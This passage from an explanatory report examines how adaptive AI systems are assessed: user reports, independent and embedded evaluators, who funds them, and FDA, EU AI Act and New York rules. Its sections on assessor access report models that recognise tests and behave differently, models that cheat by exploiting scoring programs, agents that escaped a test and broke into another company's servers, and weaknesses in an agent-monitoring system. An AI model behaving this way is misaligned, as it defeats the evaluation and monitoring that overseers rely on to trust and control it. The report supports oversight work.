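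Paying users does not settle who is responsible. Users who report a problem to a company still depend on the company to fix it, and may have less influence than if they went public. Deng and colleagues want users to be able to organise independently and outside testers to have legal protection. A maker could also treat a lack of complaints as proof of safety and test less before release, leaving nurses and patients to discover faults it should have found. The case for user-driven assessment is much stronger for problems that show up only on the ward than for those a competent maker could find first.

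### How does a report become evidence?

A report like "The robot was strange again" gives an engineer little to work with. In WeAudit, users describe what they observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the result would look like without the problem. The last answer often clarifies what the user objected to, even if nobody adopts the suggested fix. Users can also mark a report as relevant to their own identity or to people they know, which gives developers some context without requiring detailed personal information.

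A report about a robot should also include the time, the errand, the software version and the robot's location, so that staff can try to reproduce the failure. If the failure happens on one errand in ten, staff have only a 65 per cent chance of seeing it in ten repeats, and would need 29 repeats for a 95 per cent chance. A few successful deliveries therefore do not prove that the nurse's report was wrong.

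Other people can check whether a report makes sense, but relying on a majority vote can exclude reports from a minority. On average, 80 per cent of the people who checked a WeAudit report said they could understand why the user found the result harmful. In a few cases, most of the checkers did not understand the harm but all of the researchers did. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from people whose groups had few members among the checkers.

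Suppose only members of a certain group would recognise a harm, and they make up 10 per cent of the checkers. If five randomly chosen checkers vote on a report of that harm, the chance that at least three belong to the group is less than 1 per cent, so a majority vote would almost always reject the report. Recording the disagreement and asking people from the affected group would be better than discarding the report. In the WeAudit study, discussion helped the professionals to understand why people disagreed.

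The next step is triage, or deciding what to deal with first. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research told the National Academies workshop that an organisation can multiply how undesirable an event is by how likely it is. A hospital might give late linen a severity of 1 and a wrong drug a severity of 1,000. If linen is late on 5 per cent of errands and the drug is wrong on one in 10,000, the scores are 0.05 and 0.1. The wrong drug comes first, even though late linen is 500 times as common and would probably produce far more reports.

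Several professionals in the WeAudit study said they would use users' surprise to help decide what to fix first. One reasoned that a surprising result could attract media attention. Deng and colleagues point out that setting priorities this way may serve the company's reputation more than the people it has harmed. Familiar problems can also be just as serious as surprising ones.

Finally, the person who reported the problem should hear what happened. During the Twitter tests, a Twitter engineer told users that the cropping algorithm did not use facial recognition, which helped them rule out one explanation. Reporters can also check whether a repair worked. In 2020, Google announced that it had fixed its translation software's tendency to choose "he" or "she" according to stereotypes about jobs and activities. Users found the same fault in other languages the following year. If a hospital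 tells the nurse which update is supposed to fix her problem, she can watch for it on her next round.

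## What do independent assessors add, and what do they need?

A nurse who reports a fault in the hospital's robot depends on the maker to investigate it, and the maker may prefer whichever explanation requires the cheapest fix. The hospital could instead hire an outside laboratory, which has no sales to protect and may employ specialists that neither the hospital nor the maker has.

Assessors who don't share the maker's interests are most useful when the evidence is open to interpretation. In a risk report from February 2026, the AI company Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reviewed the argument and some non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR was less critical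 of the company's August report. It agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's staff could have raised the same objections, but only by contradicting their employer in public.

An independent assessor can also compare developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies each let METR test their most capable internal model, which they would be unlikely to let a competitor do. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company has just released a product.

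But the laboratory doesn't know that two patients on this ward have the same surname. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, makes a similar point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. He says it is very difficult to ensure that we can learn much from test results about settings other than those tested. The hospital still has to supply the errands, the floor plan and the nurses' reports.

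### Auditing the results or assuring the process

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish an audit from assurance, which is broader. An outside auditor who checks the robot's delivery records might find that four in every hundred deliveries went wrong. To learn why nobody noticed for six months, an assessor providing assurance would also have to ask how staff collect and review those records.

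Some researchers borrow the terms "audit" and "assurance" from accounting, where an audit checks a firm's statements and assurance also examines how the firm produces its records. For them, an audit looks for problems in an AI system's results, usually after release. Assurance covers both results and process, continues throughout the system's life and includes advice on how to improve. Other researchers use "audit" for both jobs, so a hospital that pays for an audit should check what it will include.

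Their assurance process works like this:

1. The assessor identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities.
2. The assessor interviews them about each stage of the system's life, from the original reason for building it to monitoring in use, and collects data, code, models and documents.
3. The assessor grades each part of the work twice, once for process and once for outcome, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".
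4. The assessor gives the whole system one of four overall grades and recommends improvements. One of the four grades means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

The process and outcome grades in step 3 can differ. The hospital might ask every ward how it moves medicines before buying the robot, and so earn a good process grade for fitting the robot into existing work. It would still get a poor outcome grade if the robot disrupted the medicine round.

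Kim and colleagues tried the process on two real systems. One was a tool for labelling business documents, which a large private firm had built and already abandoned. They interviewed four employees there, one of whom said the team had built "something that no one was asking for". The other system, still in testing, helped a public agency to allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people there, including three end users. One end user wanted to know how the model affected people further down the line but had no way to find out.

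These trials tested only part of the process. The researchers collected no data, performance figures or documentation from either system, so the trials show little about how well the process assesses outcomes. The researchers also used the interviews about the document tool to design the grading scale, which makes that case a poor test of the scale. Six experts who watched a ten-minute presentation were mostly positive, but the researchers had recruited them through their own contacts. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which sells assurance services, sponsors the university centre that helped to fund the study.

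Kim and colleagues suggest that when money is short, assurance may be most valuable early, before a team builds something nobody needs. An early review of a taskable robot could establish whether the wards want one, but the assessor would have to come back to examine any errands the wards invent later.

### What can an assessor claim with each kind of access?

An assessor's conclusions are limited by what the company lets the assessor see. Vadlamani and colleagues note that outside researchers and users typically have only black-box access, while trusted third parties often have "grey-box" access, a partial view of the inner workings. In practice, there are at least four levels of access.

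| Access | What the assessor can examine | A claim it could support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What the released system does | "The robot went to the wrong room in 4 of 200 trials" | Why it failed, and how unreleased versions behave |
| Deeper technical access | Unreleased versions, recorded reasoning, the system without its safeguards | "Without its safeguards, the model can do this dangerous task" | Whether the company acted on the result |
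| Internal documents and staff | Test records, safety arguments, incident logs, interviews | "The maker's evidence supports its safety claim" | What the maker held back, and what changed after the visit |
| Continuing presence | Training, updates and safeguards as they change | "The safeguard kept working through three updates" | Anything outside the agreed scope, including each customer's use |

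The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed a comparable scale in January 2026. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" range from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that is meant to withstand deception.

METR's later work at Anthropic shows what access to documents and staff can add. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, which nobody could work out by using its chatbot. The team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

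According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. An assessor who had only interviewed staff might have reported a much larger effect.

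METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which left readers with far less evidence than METR had. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

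His concern about rivals is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. METR at least had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. Otherwise, readers could not tell a conclusion with little evidence from one whose evidence is secret.

### What if the system recognises the test?

More access also helps with systems that behave differently when they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deception by AI systems, reported that a model more often mentioned being tested as an experimental training run went on. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

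Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks, but recognises 99 per cent of tests as tests and always obeys the rule in those. It will break the rule in only 0.05 per cent of tests, so it has an 86 per cent chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If it passes them all, assessors using the rule of three would estimate its failure rate at no more than about 1 per cent. As with trials that leave out emergencies, more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

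An assessor who can read the model's recorded reasoning can count how often it mentions a test. This count is only a lower limit on how often the model recognises one, because it might do so without writing that down. The assessor can also make tests harder to distinguish from real work. On a ward, for example, a few test deliveries with harmless packages could go out among the ordinary ones, and only the head nurse would know which they were.

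A product may behave differently in tests because its maker designed it to. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An assessor with access to the code is more likely to find such a trick than one who sees only the test results.

None of this shows that current systems are hiding long-term plans. Mallen told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to serve goals far beyond them.

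However, models game the task itself often enough to distort results. In June 2026, METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The highest estimate was many times the lowest, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting the scoring program. The estimate may be too high if cheating counts as success, because the model may not have done the work, and too low if it counts as failure, because the model might have managed the task honestly. An assessor needs the full record of each attempt to see which ones involved cheating, and readers need to know how the assessor counted them.

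Assessors need time as well as access. OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed on five business days for testing a model called Astra before release, but SecureBio received four. It reduced the scope of its assessment and published the reason, so readers could take the shorter period into account. According to AEF-1, a standard for minimum evaluation conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

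### Testing without an invitation

Most outside testers have no agreement with the company. To find out whether a chatbot will give dangerous instructions, for example, a researcher has to ask for them, which may look like misuse. The company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against people who test its system in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for this testing. Neither gives testers access beyond the public interface. The protection they offer also depends heavily on who decides what counts as good faith.

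In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed standard flaw reports, company programmes to receive them, and a way of passing each report to everyone it concerns. Computer security researchers have long followed a similar practice, in which they tell the people who can repair a fault, allow time for the repair and then publish.

Coordination matters for AI because many products share an underlying model. Suppose a hospital finds that its robot reads "U" on a drug order as a zero instead of "units". If the fault lies in a language model that other robot makers also use, telling one maker would protect only that maker's customers.

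### Assessors inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months, often on its premises and with its equipment. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and to give them "employee-like access" to internal systems. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that mentions independent evaluators.

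Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Accenture already had a separate agreement to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest.

OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement before the pledges. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

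METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in the monitoring, which outsiders using a public interface could hardly have discovered. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary in October. This time, the assessors could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

The exercise also shows how quickly such findings can go out of date. The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. By the time the summary appeared, OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, which would require a follow-up check.

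### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR when it investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In a post quoted in the Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job, and that nobody told him what he had done wrong. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that their former colleagues were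 now afraid to speak.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their letter described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors. It did not say what information was involved, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

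The dispute could affect assessments even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who are unsure what they are allowed to discuss may avoid telling an assessor anything useful. Companies also have secrets to protect, and several AI companies fear that embedded evaluators could take information to their rivals. Written rules on what staff may discuss, agreed before an assessment starts, would help with both problems.

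### What did OpenAI agree to in November?

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment (whether the models do what their developers intend) and one of monitoring.
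- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to that of a specialist adviser.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce staff were due to start six weeks of work in early December. They would have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' recorded reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions.

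Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, so its public report will cover only released ones. Transluce can say which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

Transluce says it will not have "employee-level" access. Critics have complained of limited access across the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an assessor has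 missed. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, objecting that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

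These terms give the assessors more access than a public interface does, and Transluce's right to report refusals will help readers judge what it could not see. To support a claim that safeguards keep working as models change, assessors would need access for longer than six weeks, or again after updates. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

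### Who pays the assessors?

An assessor that depends on a company's fees may hesitate to criticise it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. An assessor can also become dependent on a company without receiving a fee from it.

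| Arrangement | Who pays | What could still compromise independence |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products |
| METR's assessments | METR, from donations | AI companies supply access and free computing |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing and workspace | OpenAI approves staff and access |
| Proposed pooled fund | AI companies jointly | Each company would still control access |

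METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to CNBC (2026), and it does not accept payment from AI companies for its assessments. In August, it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. An organisation with that much funding from other sources can criticise a company without endangering its budget.

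But METR needs companies to give it access. It has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some people involved in one assessment had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since adopted a policy on conflicts of interest. Its criticism of Anthropic's February report suggests that these ties have not silenced it, though readers can't tell from published reports what an assessor chose to leave out.

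Avoiding personal ties altogether would be difficult. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers. A hospital would face the same problem if the only engineers who understood its robot had once worked for the maker. The hospital could still ask them to disclose this, and it could have someone else check their work.

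### Are there enough of them?

The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If every assessment took 11 weeks, like the one at Anthropic, a team could finish four a year. Companies may change their models many times in that period.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how this shortage can affect an assessment. Mother Jones reports that three researchers spent a total of six days on site, with so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. AI can help assessors search large records, but people have to check what it finds, which takes up some of the time saved.

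Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to pay for more assessors and weaken their ties to individual companies. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. In late 2025, METR (2025) said that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in the following year, so a $50 million contribution might support ten projects of that size.

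The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors, so an assessor could publish an unwelcome report without losing income. Assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period, and would have a protected way to report interference. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent. It says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

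Pooling the money would not give assessors access. A company could pay its share and still limit assessors to four days of testing or a short list of approved employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power and that only a legal requirement would change this. The fund might also be cautious about upsetting the industry, since all its main contributors would belong to it. Because the plan covers general-purpose AI, the hospital would still have to pay for someone to assess the robot on its own wards.

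## What does the law require once an adaptive system is in use?

Independent assessors mostly depend on a company's permission, but a regulator can make cooperation a condition of selling the product. The law can let a regulator approve planned changes in advance, require somebody to monitor the product in use, or require outside audits. Most of the detailed rules come from medicine, but they don't cover everything in a hospital. In the United States, a robot that carries trays is probably not a medical device, because nobody intends it to diagnose or treat a patient.

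### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and the maker generally has to apply again before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its software every few months could have to apply again each time. Since December 2022, federal law has let the company submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes listed in it without a new application.

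FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what such a plan should contain. The guidance is not binding, and FDA reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- A description of each planned change.
- A protocol for developing and testing each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests will control the risks.

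For example, the FDA cleared Apple's Hypertension Notification Feature with a plan in September 2025. The feature uses the Apple Watch's light sensor to follow the pulse at the wrist, looks for patterns over 30 days and tells some wearers that they may have high blood pressure. Among the 1,863 people in the main study who provided enough data to analyse, it notified 41 per cent of those with high blood pressure and about 8 per cent of those without it (FDA, 2025). It therefore misses more than half of cases, and Apple has to tell users that no notification doesn't mean normal blood pressure.

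The plan lets Apple retrain the model, adjust its basic settings, store its numbers at lower precision and add demographic information as an input. Apple can also change the rule that triggers a notification, or reduce the amount of data the feature needs before sending one.

For some updates, participants wear one watch every day, on whichever wrist they prefer. If the watch itself also changes, they wear two, one on each wrist. The researchers assign the wrists at random and participants swap the watches on day 15 of 30, so that a difference between wrists is not mistaken for a difference between watches. In both tests, Apple must show that the new version is "non-inferior" to the first release, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

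Comparing every version with the first release stops small losses from adding up, as the fixed reference does in Lonkar's audit. But the public summary leaves out the margin and the number of participants, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse a version could be and still be accepted.

Apple cannot use the plan to sell the feature for checking whether blood pressure treatment is working, because that would be a new intended use. The software also cannot keep learning on the wearer's wrist, because Apple has to finish training each version and lock it before release. If Apple departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it has to apply again. Selling the changed product without doing so would break federal law, and the FDA could seek to have it seized.

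The guidance allows for more learning than Apple's plan does. FDA will consider updates that software makes automatically, and suggests that makers set limits on them. It will also consider changes that differ from one hospital to the next, if the maker explains which local conditions call for them. But each change has to be specific enough to test, so a plan to "adapt to whatever the ward needs" would not qualify.

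### How well did one planned change get tested?

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports an update made under such a plan. The product, Fibresolve, analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease that is hard to tell apart from more than 200 others. Version 1 used only the scan, and version 2 adds the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath). If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1.

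The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients whose scans had supported the original authorisation.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified (of 83) | 34 | 37 |
| Patients without it whom it correctly ruled out (of 217) | 188 | 191 |

The plan allowed sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software identified, to fall by up to ten percentage points. It rose by 3.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.2 to 9.1). The bottom of that range is well above −10, so version 2 passed, but the difference is too small to show that it is better. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, who are the hardest to diagnose from a scan, both versions found only 11.8 per cent of cases.

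A ten-point allowance is generous for a product that originally found only 41 per cent of cases. With enough patients, a version that was truly five points worse could pass.

The choice of patients is a bigger concern. Testing both versions on the same 300 patients makes the comparison more precise, but their records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test can't show how well either version works on today's patients and scanners. A company that tests version after version on one group may also choose versions that happen to suit that group. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve. An outside laboratory could not easily repeat the work because the full design is secret.

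### When does a change need a new assessment in the EU?

The European Union's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and software for choosing job applicants. Before release, the provider (the company that markets the system under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change after release is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes its intended purpose.

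Article 43(4) also has an exemption for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The EU exemption expressly covers the kind of learning that Apple's plan excludes.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must record, and that EU medical device law has no directly equivalent concept of substantial modification. A provider might write "the model will retrain each month on new patients" and later find that an assessor wanted limits on how much its accuracy could change.

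The Act also covers customers who find new uses for a product. Suppose a hospital starts using a general chatbot, not classed as high-risk, to decide which emergency patients to see first. Emergency triage is on the Act's high-risk list, so under Article 25 the hospital becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original company must give the hospital information and access to help it, unless the company had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

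This makes the organisation that chose the task responsible, which is fair when the maker could not have known about that task. But the hospital may be unable to carry out the duties it has acquired, because the company that holds the evidence about how the chatbot was trained may have no obligation to the hospital.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law adopted in July 2026, postponed them until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Commission may also limit the Act's requirements where device law already protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide on those limits, so device makers do not yet know exactly what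 they will have to do.

### Duties to keep watching

Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 72 will require providers to monitor their systems after sale. They must follow a written plan and collect evidence of how each system performs for as long as it is in use. Some of this evidence will come from deployers, the Act's word for organisations and professionals that use AI in their work. Under Article 26, a deployer such as a hospital must monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

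Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to somebody's health or a breach of fundamental rights. They generally have to do so within 15 days of learning about the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Medical devices have their own EU reporting rules, so the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights for them.

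The definition leaves out near misses. If software recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse notices in time, nobody has been harmed and Article 73 does not apply. The hospital would learn as much from this error as from one that reached the patient. The provider could still request reports of such cases under its monitoring plan, but that is largely its own choice.

Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's output affects the data it later learns from. Providers of systems that keep learning must reduce the risk of biased outputs returning as inputs, and take measures against any loops that remain. Suppose a model warns staff about 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without early treatment. The staff treat all 100, and only 15 develop it. A model retrained on these records may estimate the risk for such patients at 15 per cent and stop warning about them. The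 next 100 would then miss the early treatment that lowered the rate in the first group. The Act does not prescribe a method for preventing this, but the provider could record who received early treatment and allow for it when retraining.

In the United States, device makers must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Rules for detecting a gradual decline in performance are less settled. *From Bench to Bedside* describes draft FDA guidance from 2025 that discusses plans for detecting changes in a device's data after release. Because the guidance is a draft, it does not require device makers to have such a plan.

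Incident reports, like users' complaints, miss errors that nobody notices. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) argue that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough for monitoring generative AI in health care, partly because users change what they ask as they gain experience. Most of the authors work for Google, which sells such systems, though their argument supports more monitoring by companies like their own. The researchers want developers to track changes in the system while hospitals track safety in daily work, but they acknowledge that the two often can't combine their data.

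Carmakers already have duties of this kind under UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver steering. The manufacturer must monitor safety-relevant incidents that the system causes, correct weaknesses that appear on the road and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. The car also records when the system switches on or off and when it signals the driver to take over, so investigators do not have to rely on the driver's memory. These duties are easier to meet for a system with one function on one type of road than for a robot that takes any errand.

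### Who has to let outsiders in?

Monitoring duties leave much of the evidence with the maker, and some lawmakers also want an independent check. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, from 2028. A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its products, because products can change between audits. If a developer updates a model every month, an audit that examines one version covers only one of the twelve released that year.

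In its original form, California's 2025 bill SB 813 proposed having the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and giving certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Certifiers competing for customers might then be tempted to set easy standards. Another California bill from 2025, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by them.

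The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. A company that dropped its independent evaluators would face criticism, but the accord itself gives nobody the power to fine the company.

### What happened when New York required audits?

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

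The central measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.28/0.40, or 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied, although the figure might help a candidate who sues for discrimination.

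For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrules human judgement. An employer that decides its managers have the final say can conclude that the law does not apply, and need not tell anyone why. Outsiders therefore cannot distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that has no such tool, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

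The State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement of the law. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and also criticised how the city handled complaints.

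The 17 cases were only possible violations, but a gap between one and 17 is hard to explain by differences of opinion alone. DCI Consulting adds that the city promised to adopt most of the recommendations. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also calls for further research on how these tools affect employees.

New York's experience is good evidence that a duty to audit achieves little if employers can decide for themselves whether it applies and the regulator seldom checks. It is weaker evidence about whether audits make hiring fairer, because so few audits became public. A law for frontier developers would be easier to enforce in one respect, because there are only a handful of them and they are already well known.

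Illinois took a different approach to hiring by amending its Human Rights Act, which since January 2026 has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer there can't comply just by publishing a bad result, but a rejected applicant may struggle to prove discrimination without the figures that a New York audit is supposed to provide.

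### Where do users have a formal role?

These laws mostly treat users as people to inform. The organisation that buys a system has more rights and duties than the person who works with it.

| Rules | Role of the organisation using the system | Role of the individual |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | Should receive updated instructions | Should be told about changes that affect use, but has no part in approving them |
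| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Must monitor the system, report danger and stop using it | Can complain to a regulator, and workers must be told before their employer uses such a system |
| New York City hiring law | Must obtain and publish an audit | Must receive notice, and can complain |
| White House Accord | None | None |

A nurse is not normally a deployer under the AI Act, because she uses the system under the hospital's authority. The hospital must assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with suitable training and authority, and she might be one of them. The Act does not require the provider to test the errands she cares about. Someone who uses an AI system at home for private purposes is not a deployer either.

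A right to complain may not help a job applicant whom a program ranked last, because the applicant sees only a rejection. If the employer has decided that New York's law does not apply, the applicant may never learn that a program was used.

### Should approvals be fixed or flexible?

Freezing a product at its approved version can be bad for patients. Freyer and colleagues report that the expense of a new EU assessment often leads manufacturers to sell a static model, which gradually loses accuracy as patients and medical practice change. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, warns that regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements for patients. If a company discovers that its model works badly for older patients, a fixed approval could leave hospitals using that model even after a better version is ready.

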